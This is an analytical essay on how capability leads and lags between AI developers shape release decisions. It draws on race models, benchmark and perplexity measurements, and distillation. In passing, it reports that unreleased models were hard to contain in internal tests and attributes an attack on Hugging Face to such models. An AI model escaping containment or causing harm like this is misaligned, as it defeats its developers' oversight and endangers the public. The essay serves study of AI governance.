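# How leads and lags between AI developers shape what they deploy

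## Leads, lags and the choice of what to deploy

At any given time, one AI developer usually knows how to build more capable systems than the others, and the size of its lead affects what each developer deploys, how soon, and after how much testing. Economists and political scientists study this with formal models of races between governments or between companies. Officials and company executives debate it less formally, mostly when someone proposes slowing down.

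A developer with a system stronger than anything its rivals have released can release it, release a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, faced a similar choice. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for the news site Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Her more than two dozen unnamed sources described a debate over whether to go on releasing frontier models, keep future ones for internal use, or stop training new ones.

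By then OpenAI had postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to gain time to meet its own safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), an article in a Brazilian business magazine. It had also released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, while keeping the systems that worried its staff inside the company.

### What a developer knows and what it deploys

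Capability knowledge is what a developer knows how to build, including systems it hasn't released. Deployed capability is how powerful a system the developer puts into use, which can be less than its knowledge allows.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to use a dangerous technology, and the distinction between what a player knows how to build and what it deploys is central to the model. A player with knowledge at level 2 can deploy at level 2, at level 1 or not at all. Deploying at the limit of one's knowledge is called full deployment, and deploying one level below it is called partial. Unless a player has completely mastered the technology, the chance of a disaster depends on the gap between its knowledge level and its deployment level. The reasoning is that the most capable version a developer can build is usually also the newest, so the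 developer has had the least time to test it.

Developers normally see only what their rivals deploy. Suppose developer A can build systems at level 8 on some scale but sells one at level 6, while developer B can build and sell level 6. The two products look equal to customers and to B, so B thinks it has caught up, but A knows it is two levels ahead. If B decides how much testing to skip based on how close the race is, it will assume a tie when it is actually two levels behind.

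Frontier developers typically treat internal pretraining metrics as trade secrets, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI's chief scientist nevertheless published a series of perplexity measurements, which show how well a model predicts the next piece of text before any further training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that publishing them gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that shared safety measures justified doing so. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the graph as showing a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. He also noted that perplexity misses everything a model gains in later training, so it gives only a partial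 view of what OpenAI knows how to build.

Deployment also changes what rivals know how to do. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and disclosed little about its methods. According to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), the release alone showed competitors that the approach worked at scale, and they redirected their efforts toward it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. The timing doesn't prove that o1 led to R1, but a leader deciding whether to release a model has to allow for the possibility that the release will help rivals develop their own.

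An AI system can do harm even while its developer waits to release it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Mills attributes the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to unreleased models. The formal models mostly leave this out. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a player that deploys nothing causes no disaster. In one version of the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms' internal capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time, and a hidden system creates neither profit nor risk until the firm deploys it. Anyone applying these results to a real company should count heavy internal use as a kind of deployment, even though rivals can't see it.

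### Gaps, lags and stakes

The leader is the developer with more capability knowledge, and the follower (many papers write "laggard") is the one with less. In the example above, A is the leader even though its product is no better than B's. The capability gap is the difference in their capability knowledge at a given date, measured on some scale of capability. The gap between A and B is two levels. The calendar lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current level. If A first knew how to build a level-6 system in March, and B reaches that level now, in September, B lags by six months.

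The gap in capability between two developers and the lag in time between them can move in different directions. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries on a capability index that runs from 0, for AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its illustrative scenario, a leader at full speed takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the index and about 3 months to cover the second, because better models speed up research. A follower that stays half the index behind therefore lags by about 15 months when the leader is at the midpoint and about 3 months when the leader reaches the end, so a shrinking lag doesn't necessarily mean that the follower is catching up in capability.

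Gan also distinguishes the lag from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could pause and stay ahead. The two differ because a follower that has been learning from the leader has less left to copy as it gets closer. In his scenario, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan took both figures as inputs from another group's scenario, so they illustrate the distinction but aren't evidence about any real pair of countries.

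Models often reduce this to two situations. In a gap state, one developer knows more than the other, so A can build level 2 and B only level 1. In a tie state, the follower has caught up and both can build level 2. Real developers are never exactly equal, and Stafford and colleagues say their sharp distinction between gap and tie is a simplification.

The safety-performance tradeoff is that a more powerful deployment raises both the chance of winning and the chance of a disaster. A company that lets its AI agents work on live systems without human approval will finish more work than a cautious competitor, but will catch fewer of the agents' mistakes before they do damage. Some authors describe the tradeoff as a division of a budget. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, for example, has each actor divide resources between performance and safety. For deployment decisions, a choice between versions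 of a system is a more natural description.

Enmity is how bad a developer considers a rival's victory, on a scale from 0 for its own victory to 1 for a shared disaster. A developer with enmity 0.3 would accept up to a 30% chance of shared disaster to turn certain defeat into victory. In Stafford and colleagues' example, Britain would be unlikely to give up safety for speed to catch up with an American weapons programme, whereas Russia might. They assume that enmity stays below 1, so that each side would rather lose than share in a catastrophe.

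### How a model of a race works

A game-theoretic model of a race specifies who the players are, what each knows and can do, how their choices lead to outcomes, and how much each player likes each outcome. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of plans in which no player would gain by changing only its own plan, though the outcome may be terrible for all of them.

The state is everything about the present that affects what can happen next. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it is the two players' knowledge levels. In Fudenberg and Koh's, it is the two firms' capabilities and a safety threshold, the highest capability that carries no risk of disaster. A Markov strategy is a rule for choosing an action based only on the current state. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a set of such rules, one for each player, where no player can gain by switching to a different rule in any state,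 including states that play never reaches.

This example with two states uses invented numbers. Winning is worth 0, losing −0.4 and a shared disaster −1, so enmity is 0.4. Releasing a system today has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and otherwise leads to a win. Further safety work would remove the risk.

In the tie state, both developers have the system. If both hold back, each is equally likely to finish the safety work first and win, which is worth −0.2 to each. But a developer that releases while its rival holds back gets −0.1, because it faces the risk of disaster but no risk of defeat. Each therefore does better by releasing if it expects the other to hold back. If both release, luck decides whose system counts, and each gets −0.1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.28. Holding back against a rival that releases is worse, at −0.1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = −0.46. Both developers therefore release, even though both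 would be better off if neither did.

In the gap state, only the leader has the system. Releasing it at once is worth −0.1 to the leader. If the leader waits, either it finishes the safety work and wins, or the follower catches up first and they enter the tie state, which is worth −0.28. Waiting is therefore worth −0.07 if the chance of being caught is 25%, so the leader waits, but −0.14 if the chance is 50%, so it releases. The leader switches from waiting to releasing when the chance of being caught rises above about 36%.

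With the one-in-four chance, the equilibrium is "wait when ahead, release when tied". "Perfect" means that the leader has to value the tie state by what the two would really do there, so it can't plan on mutual restraint that neither would keep to. "Markov" means that they play the tie state in the same way whether the follower caught up by research or by theft. That excludes a plan such as "hold back for as long as the other side does, and race for ever if it stops", which depends on remembering past moves. Stafford and colleagues confine themselves to Markov strategies to study changes in material conditions, such as how bad it would be to lose. Fudenberg and Koh also look at strategies with memory, which many bargains between rivals depend on.

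A model can also have more than one equilibrium. If enmity in the example is cut to 0.1, mutual restraint in the tie state becomes stable, because holding back is worth −0.05 and releasing alone is worth −0.1. Mutual release also remains stable, and the model doesn't determine which of the two will happen. When there are several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest risk of disaster, so their results describe a best case.

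The example leaves out something important: the follower has nothing to release until it catches up. Real followers have systems too.

### Two intuitions about leads

Much of the argument about leads rests on two intuitions. One is that a large lead gives the leader room for caution. A developer a year ahead can spend six months on testing and still be ahead, so people who worry about safety may want a careful developer to get well in front. The other is that a close race makes everyone careless, since any delay may let a rival win. Arbel and Tokson argue more broadly that treating AI development as a race rewards speed over caution, whoever is in front.

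Both intuitions are plausible, but each can fail. A lead gives room for caution only if it lasts as long as the pause, the leader knows it is ahead, and the leader wants to use the lead for safety. Even then, the intuition covers only the leader, while the total danger also depends on what the follower does. In a close race, a follower that catches up has a stronger position, but it also understands the technology better than before, and that changes which risks are worth taking. Intuition can't settle how these effects add up, because that depends on quantities such as enmity and the quality of the follower's system.

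### Rival states and rival firms

Among the formal work, Stafford and colleagues' *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about great powers, as is Gan's paper in effect, while Fudenberg and Koh write about firms that maximise profit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, and Stafford and colleagues see similar dynamics among technology companies. But two things change when results for firms are applied to states, or the reverse.

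One factor is who bears the harm from a disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits but does them no other harm, so they don't take harm to the public into account. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms did. Stafford and colleagues also consider a disaster that mainly hurts whoever deployed the system. This removes one reason to rush, which is to win before a reckless rival can cause a disaster for everyone.

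The other is how much a rival's win matters. Firms that don't hate each other can still act as if enmity were high, even with only market share at stake, if they ignore harm to outsiders. Suppose a firm is worth 100 if it wins, 40 if a rival wins and nothing after a disaster. A rival's win leaves it 60 worse off than winning, and a disaster leaves it 100 worse off, so its enmity is 60/100, or 0.6. If its managers also counted 500 of harm to other people, a disaster would be 600 worse than winning, and enmity would drop to 0.1.

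The models also differ in whether anybody wins. Arbel and Tokson object that AI competition has no finish line. Their objection is a real problem for Stafford and colleagues' model, in which a successful deployment ends the game, although they allow the prize to be a short-term advantage if it is important enough. It is less of a problem for Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which profits continue until a disaster stops them.

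### The order of an assessment

Assessing a particular lead takes several steps, and most of them need the answer to an earlier one.

1. Measure the gap, and say whether the measurement covers capability knowledge or only deployed systems.
2. Estimate how fast the gap will close. A six-month lag means little until one knows how long it would last if the leader slowed down.
3. Work out what the leader and the follower will each deploy, given the gap, their enmity and how good the follower's system already is.
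4. Ask whether the leader can afford to slow down, which depends on how the follower would respond as well as on the size of the lead.
5. Allow for what each side knows. Developers act on the gap they believe in, and a follower may be wrong about it by a whole generation of models.
6. Compare the predictions with experiments on people playing such games, and with what companies have done when they were ahead or behind.
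7. Only then write release rules or bargains that depend on the gap, since a rule that suits a secure leader may be a bad one for a leader about to be caught.

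## Measuring the size of a lead

The capability gap and the calendar lag measure the same lead in different units, and the gap equals the lag multiplied by the pace of progress. If the leader is 2 points ahead on some scale and has been gaining 14 points a year, it was at the follower's current level about seven weeks (2/14 of a year) ago.

A convenient scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining many test results into one score for each model. In early September 2026 the two leading models were 2 points apart, and the best score had been rising by 14 to 15 points a year. Dividing the gap by that rate gives a lag of 1.6 to 1.7 months.

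The pace can change, though. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini*, a results page for an older model, lists 173 as the best score, against 167 for GPT-6 Astra at its release in early September. If both figures are on the same scale, the frontier gained 6 points in about three months, which would have taken five months at the earlier pace. At that rate, 24 points a year, a 2-point gap is a lag of only one month. But Epoch re-estimates the index as new results come in, so some of the rise may come from changes to the scale. The leading pair may also have changed, because Google released Gemini 4 Neon in mid-November.

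Dividing by the pace also treats progress as smooth, but the public sees it in jumps. Suppose a leader releases a model scoring 158 in January and one scoring 167 in September, and a follower releases a model scoring 160 in October. By release date, the follower is one month behind, because the leader first passed 160 in September. Dividing the 7-point gap by the pace gives almost six months. The leader must have learned to build a 160-point system at some time between its two releases, but the scores alone don't show when.

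### What a small error does to the answer

Suppose the two leading models score 167 and 165, and each score could be wrong by 2 points in either direction. The true gap could then be anywhere from 6 points, a lag of about five months, to −2 points, which would put the supposed follower ahead. The scores are unlikely to be wrong by the maximum in opposite directions, and if the errors are independent they combine to about 2.8 points (the square root of 2² + 2²). The gap could still be anywhere from −0.8 points, with the follower three weeks ahead, to 4.8 points, with the leader four months ahead.

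The 2-point error is made up, but Epoch publishes confidence bounds with each score, and anyone quoting a gap of one or two points should check them first. Using 14 rather than 15 points a year changes the answer by only three or four days. A 2-point error matters less for a large lead. A gap of 12 points would become a range of roughly 9 to 15, or about 8 to 12 months, and there would be no doubt about who was ahead.

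### Current estimates

Epoch also measured how long each model stayed at the top of the index. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. When a rival's model takes over, the length of the old leader's run is also the rival's lag at that point, which suggests that leads between companies have been short since GPT-4. But a company that replaces its own leading model ends that model's run without losing the lead, so a company can stay in front for much longer than any of its models.

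The gap between countries is larger. Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. At 14 to 15 points a year, that is a gap of 8 to 9 points. ChinaTalk notes that Epoch dates models by public release, but OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while there is evidence that Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead, bringing it to about nine, though the extra two are the writer's personal estimate.

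The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, started from computing power instead. ChinaTalk reports that, by IFP's count, the top American developers have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If the true ratio were 8, the same reasoning would give a lead of about ten months. IFP then estimates that Chinese developers recover half of the 13 months through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The remaining 6.5 months is close to Epoch's figure, but evidence on distillation is scarce, so the match is weak confirmation.

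The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, according to Gan (2026) in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage to the forum LessWrong on 30 November, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

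| Estimate | What it compares | Size of the lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A leading model and the next one to pass it | About a year for GPT-4, a little over three months for o1 | Scores of public models |
| Epoch AI, as reported by ChinaTalk | The American frontier and Chinese models | About 7 months on average | Public release dates |
| ChinaTalk | The same, counting internal models | About 9 months | Epoch's figure plus a personal estimate |
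| IFP, as reported by ChinaTalk | American and Chinese developers | 13 months, or about 6.5 after distillation | Computing power |
| AI Futures Project, as reported by Gan | The leading country and its closest rival | 4 to 8 months | Forecasters' judgement |
| Amodei | American companies with one another | Rarely more than a few months | An executive's judgement |
| Amodei | American companies and Chinese models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | An executive's judgement |

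These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. One American company can lead another by a few months while the American lead over China is seven months. Some estimates also give an average and others a limit. A lag that averages seven months could well reach nine or ten at times and still be "rarely more than 6 to 12" months.

The measured lag also depends on what the tests cover. ChinaTalk's article argues that Chinese developers are closest to the American frontier in agentic coding, where a model writes and runs software over many steps with little supervision. A lag measured on coding tasks should therefore be shorter than one measured across all subjects. The coding figure is more relevant to cyberattacks, since breaking into a system is largely a programming task. Comparisons that cover only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, measure what is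 available to the public. The followers may know how to build more capable models than these.

Some of the figures also share a source or were given to support an argument. ChinaTalk got its nine months by adding to Epoch's seven, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence. Amodei was explaining why a six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run was a serious sacrifice, and the delay looks more serious if rivals are close behind. He knows Anthropic's internal models well but doesn't have the same access to OpenAI's. The best-supported figure for the gap between public American and Chinese models is about seven months. The gap between the leading American companies is often so small that measurement error could hide which of them is ahead.

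### How a measurement goes wrong

A test stops measuring a lead once it is saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A much stronger model could score only 2 points higher on the first and no higher on the second. Epoch's results page shows how common this has become, with best scores of 99% on ARC-AGI-1, 96% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on FrontierMath Tier 4. A cluster of leading models just below the maximum is the sign of saturation. A test can also be too hard to measure a lead, because two models that both score 0% look equal even if one was close to solving several problems.

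Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its task, its tools and its memory of earlier steps. OpenAI's announcement reports a score of 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reported that score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* alongside a score of 62.7% for the same model on its standard harness. The higher score came from a harness with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. Comparing it with a rival's score on the standard harness would add 37 percentage points to the gap because of the harness alone. Two very different scores for one model on the same test are a sign of this problem, and comparing models on a common harness avoids it. A common harness can still favour a model that happens to suit it, so both results are useful.

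Developers can also train a model for the tests, either on purpose or by using practice tasks that resemble them. Such a model will do better on familiar public tests than on new or unpublished ones. If a follower seems two months behind on old tests and eight months behind on a fresh one, this kind of training is a plausible explanation, but models that weren't trained for the tests also have uneven abilities. Epoch's page compares four models from the summer of 2025 whose ECI scores all lie between 145 and 147. Their results on ARC-AGI-1 range from 41% to 67%. On ARC-AGI-2 alone, an xAI model would look like the clear leader, with 16% against 4% or 5% for the other three.

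### The lead that rivals can't see

All these measurements cover released models, but the lead that matters for a developer's choices is in capability knowledge. The lag between internal systems equals the lag between releases, plus the time the leader kept its model internal, minus the time the follower did. For example, if an American developer releases a system in January after three months of internal use, and a Chinese developer releases an equal one in August after one month, the releases are seven months apart. But the American developer had its system in October and the Chinese developer had its own in July, so the internal lag is nine months. The two months that ChinaTalk adds are an estimate of this difference in how long developers keep their models internal.

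If both developers wait equally long to release a finished model, the correction is zero. Release dates are therefore a better measure of the gap between two companies with similar habits than of the gap between a cautious company and a hasty one. They can even put developers in the wrong order. A developer that finishes a model in March and tests it until August will look slower than a rival that finishes in June and releases in July, even though it finished three months earlier. A leader that delays releases for safety will therefore appear to be losing its lead.

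There is little direct evidence of how long companies hold strong models before releasing them. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, saying that Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. Sottiaux wrote that it had made his team so much more productive that some plans moved up by six months. This is a manager's account of some product plans, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's research was six months ahead. He also didn't say when his team first got Astra.

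Liberty also cites OpenAI's 8 September announcement that a model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Astra's rollout had begun only five days earlier, so OpenAI probably already had a stronger system when customers first got Astra. A rival who estimated OpenAI's knowledge from Astra would have been out of date from the start.

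Mills's November report on the two companies' unreleased models gives more reason to think that the internal gap is large. In *AI*, a newsletter post summarizing the report, Parekh (2026) writes that recent advances had shocked the companies' own researchers and that the models were hard to contain even in internal tests. Mills had many sources, so the internal gap is unlikely to be one employee's exaggeration. But the description "far more powerful" has no scale or dates, so it doesn't measure the gap, and it doesn't show which of the two companies is ahead.

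Part of what employees see may also come from using more computing power. Parekh compares a research run at Anthropic, which produced 31 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in about 36 hours, with the most generous $200 monthly plan, which he estimates would give a customer about 3 million tokens in the same time. The Navier–Stokes result likewise involved on the order of 10,000 agents working at once. If outsiders had that much computing power, they might get released models to do some of the same things, and that part of the difference would come from resources rather than knowledge. Parekh also suggests that the public may not see today's internal models for a year or two, but his evidence doesn't establish a delay that long, and ChinaTalk allows much less time for developers holding models internally.

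### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's perplexity series is useful here because it includes a model the company hasn't released. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. The log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average, and a lower value means the model predicts the text better. A model that gave each correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

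OpenAI measures this on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, as the Hindustan Times article explains. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once the score fell below 0.8. At about 0.76, the models began to solve research problems that had been open for years. When the score falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the average probability the model gives the correct token rises from about 37% to about 47% (a geometric average). Pachocki treats the measure as central because he thinks a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict, and that later training mainly makes use of that intelligence. He expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know which. In a statement, OpenAI calls perplexity its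 "closest approximation of model IQ", for use alongside other evaluations.

Pachocki himself names four difficulties, according to Mint's *Explained*. One is that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It can measure an improvement in a model's predictions without measuring what the model can now do, and researchers at Google DeepMind add that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

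Perplexity also misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, which makes models far more capable, because it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's series shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. The best ECI score rose by about 24 points over most of that time. Perplexity alone would therefore have shown almost no gap between an obsolete model and one at the frontier.

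Log-perplexity also has an unknown floor above zero, because some of any text is unpredictable. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to mean larger gains in intelligence as models approach that floor. If the floor were 0.60, going from 1.00 to 0.90 would remove a quarter of the avoidable error, while going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half. Since a drop of 0.1 isn't a constant amount of progress, the conversion that works for the ECI doesn't work for log-perplexity.

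The remaining difficulty, comparing developers, matters most for measuring a lead. Developers use different test texts, training data and tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 100 tokens and the other cuts it into 80, the average loss per token is 0.90 for the first model and about 1.13 for the second. The second model looks much worse only because its tokens are longer. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, a measure called bits per byte, removes this distortion, though the developers would still need a common test text.

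Microsoft was able to compare its base model directly with OpenAI's. Mowshowitz quotes its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reporting that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was possible because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use its test set, which Suleyman called a special case. On the same measure, MAI-2 Base was about 0.06 behind the OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems. These figures cover only pretraining, so they don't show how the finished products compare.

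There are doubts about the OpenAI series as well. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the graph may not correct for this. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small. He wants Anthropic and Google to publish their own series, even if the numbers can't yet be compared across companies. Anthropic may find that hard before 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market flotation ends. Without Anthropic's figures, perplexity can show how far OpenAI's internal models have moved beyond its public ones, but not whether OpenAI is ahead of its closest rival.

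## Estimating how leads are lost and regained

A follower seven months behind may be about to catch up, or it may be keeping pace only because the leader's discoveries keep reaching it. To forecast the lag, an assessor needs to know how much of the follower's progress comes from its own work.

### The catch-up equation

In his model of two rival countries, Gan gives the follower two sources of progress. One is its own research. The other is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches it from the leader, which closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month:

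$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = a\,e^{\gamma t}\,\frac{\phi(F_B)}{\phi(0)} + \delta\,\max(F - F_B,\ 0)$$

Here $F$ is the leader's capability and $F_B$ is the follower's. The follower's own research starts at a speed set by $a$. That speed grows at rate $\gamma$ as the follower adds computing power, and rises with $\phi$ because better models speed up research. Diffusion closes a fraction $\delta$ of the gap each month and stops once the follower catches up, since there is nothing left to copy.

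A simplified version assumes constant research speeds and uses illustrative numbers. The leader gains 1.25 points a month, or 15 a year, which is about the recent pace on the Epoch index. The follower gains 0.75 points a month from its own research, and diffusion closes a tenth of the gap each month. If the follower is 2 points behind, diffusion adds 0.2, so it gains 0.95 points a month and falls further back. If it is 8 points behind, diffusion adds 0.8, so it gains 1.55 and catches up somewhat. At 5 points behind, it moves at the leader's speed, so the gap settles there, at a lag of four months.

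The settled gap equals the difference between the two research speeds divided by the diffusion rate, here 0.5/0.1. Halving the diffusion rate therefore doubles the gap to 10 points, or eight months, but the gap widens slowly and reaches only 7.3 points after a year. Someone who measured the lag a few months after a crackdown on copying would therefore see little of the effect.

If the leader halves its speed instead, it advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research alone, so the gap never stabilizes and the follower catches up in about 16 months. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would catch up in about five months. That is a month longer than the lag because diffusion weakens as the gap closes.

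Two followers with the same lag can catch up at very different rates when the leader slows down, so the lag alone doesn't show how quickly a follower would catch up. A more dependent follower might gain only 0.25 points a month from its own research but also close a fifth of the gap each month. It also settles 5 points and four months behind, but it needs eight months to catch a leader that stops, and it never catches one that halves its speed.

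Gan's own figures are close to the dependent follower's case. He assumes a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, and his model then implies that diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share, and it is sensitive to the assumed lag. In the constant-speed version, it is 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag. Real lags also vary more than these models suggest. Epoch AI finds that the Chinese lag has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023.

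### Published work and proven ideas

The diffusion rate combines many channels, which ChinaTalk calls drafting, after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. A follower drafts when it distills a rival's model, reads the rival's blog posts, steals the rival's files, or buys training data after the price has dropped.

A company can lose its lead by publishing its research. Google published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2017, and Arbel and Tokson point out that OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Releasing a model openly gives competitors even more to build on. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Llama, a model that Meta had released for anyone to use. However, these cases don't show how many months of lead a company loses this way, and the leader can read the follower's papers too.

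Even an outline of the leader's work can help a follower. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an account of the atomic bomb project that left out key details. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Soviet scientists used it as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of engineers. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, thought the most technical secrets were the ones that mattered. His critics thought knowing the general plan would save the Soviets time, and the historian Michael Gordin judges the critics more right than wrong. An AI company that hides its methods but announces its results is relying on much the same assumption as Groves.

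A follower also saves money by waiting. According to ChinaTalk, frontier developers pay a premium for the newest datasets and reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model trains. Sellers often offer the same material to others months later for far less. If one of two otherwise identical developers buys everything later at a tenth of the price, it can train on the same material and spend the savings elsewhere.

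Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that more efficient training methods help a follower catch up only if they help it much more than they help the leader. If a new technique cuts the computing power needed for training by a factor of ten for everyone, a leader with 16 times the follower's computing power still has 16 times as much effective computing power. The gap does narrow if only the follower gets the savings.

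### Distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, has become more valuable as American developers have moved toward reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. They now use more than half of their computing power on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower that copies the stronger model's answers gets some of the benefit without running all the failed attempts itself.

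OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in early 2025, after R1 came out. According to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published evidence of systematic campaigns by Chinese companies in February 2026. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September it had attributed more than 180 million messages over five months to five Chinese firms. ChinaTalk reports that one Alibaba campaign, aimed at software engineering and long tasks, accounted for 151 million exchanges.

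Moonshot, one of the accused companies, has denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and attributed them to a new architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). American companies also distil. Thorbecke (2026), in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, quotes Elon Musk telling a federal court that the technique is "standard practice" across the industry.

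Message counts don't measure how much capability the followers gained. The Hindustan Times article describes a more direct test, in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. That is a large gain, but the small model was learning from a much bigger one. A developer whose best model is already close to the frontier probably gains less from the same number of examples.

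Some people in the field think distillation gets too much credit. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the AI research newsletter *Interconnects*, looks at what Anthropic said the three companies had used Claude for. It judges the impact very mixed, although it allows that good data in the right area can help a developer catch up much faster. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at Zyphra, which distils models itself, argues that copied answers mostly serve as starting material and that the big gains come afterwards, from the follower's own reinforcement learning.

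Both views could be right if a model needs good examples before it can learn much from trial and error. A follower that copied such examples would avoid a slow start but still need the computing power for the rest of the training. Gan treats diffusion and computing power as separate in the catch-up equation, but if a follower needs chips to use what it copies, losing chips also lowers its diffusion rate.

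American companies have begun to block distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and flagging suspicious requests, and the results may eventually provide better evidence. Anthropic says early evidence shows that harvested data fell by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both figures come from the companies selling the models, and ChinaTalk gives several reasons why the effect may not last. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. And when a coding agent edits files and runs tests on a customer's machine, the customer sees every action even if the reasoning is hidden.

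The evidence will be hard to interpret because the United States tightened its chip rules at almost the same time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on distillation are likely to slow intermediate updates first, while limits on computing power mostly affect the large training runs behind flagship releases. The order in which releases are delayed may therefore help to show which limits caused the delays. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 has already missed its expected November release, and a source told Reuters that the new chip rules could push it into 2027.

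Followers also differ in how much they depend on copying. Independent Chinese developers are short of good data, while those inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business, as Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* explains. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his researchers from distilling other companies' models, reportedly in part to avoid trouble with Washington. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he also thought copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. In the catch-up equation, too, diffusion falls to zero as the follower draws level, so the follower can overtake only if its own research is faster than the leader's.

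### People and theft

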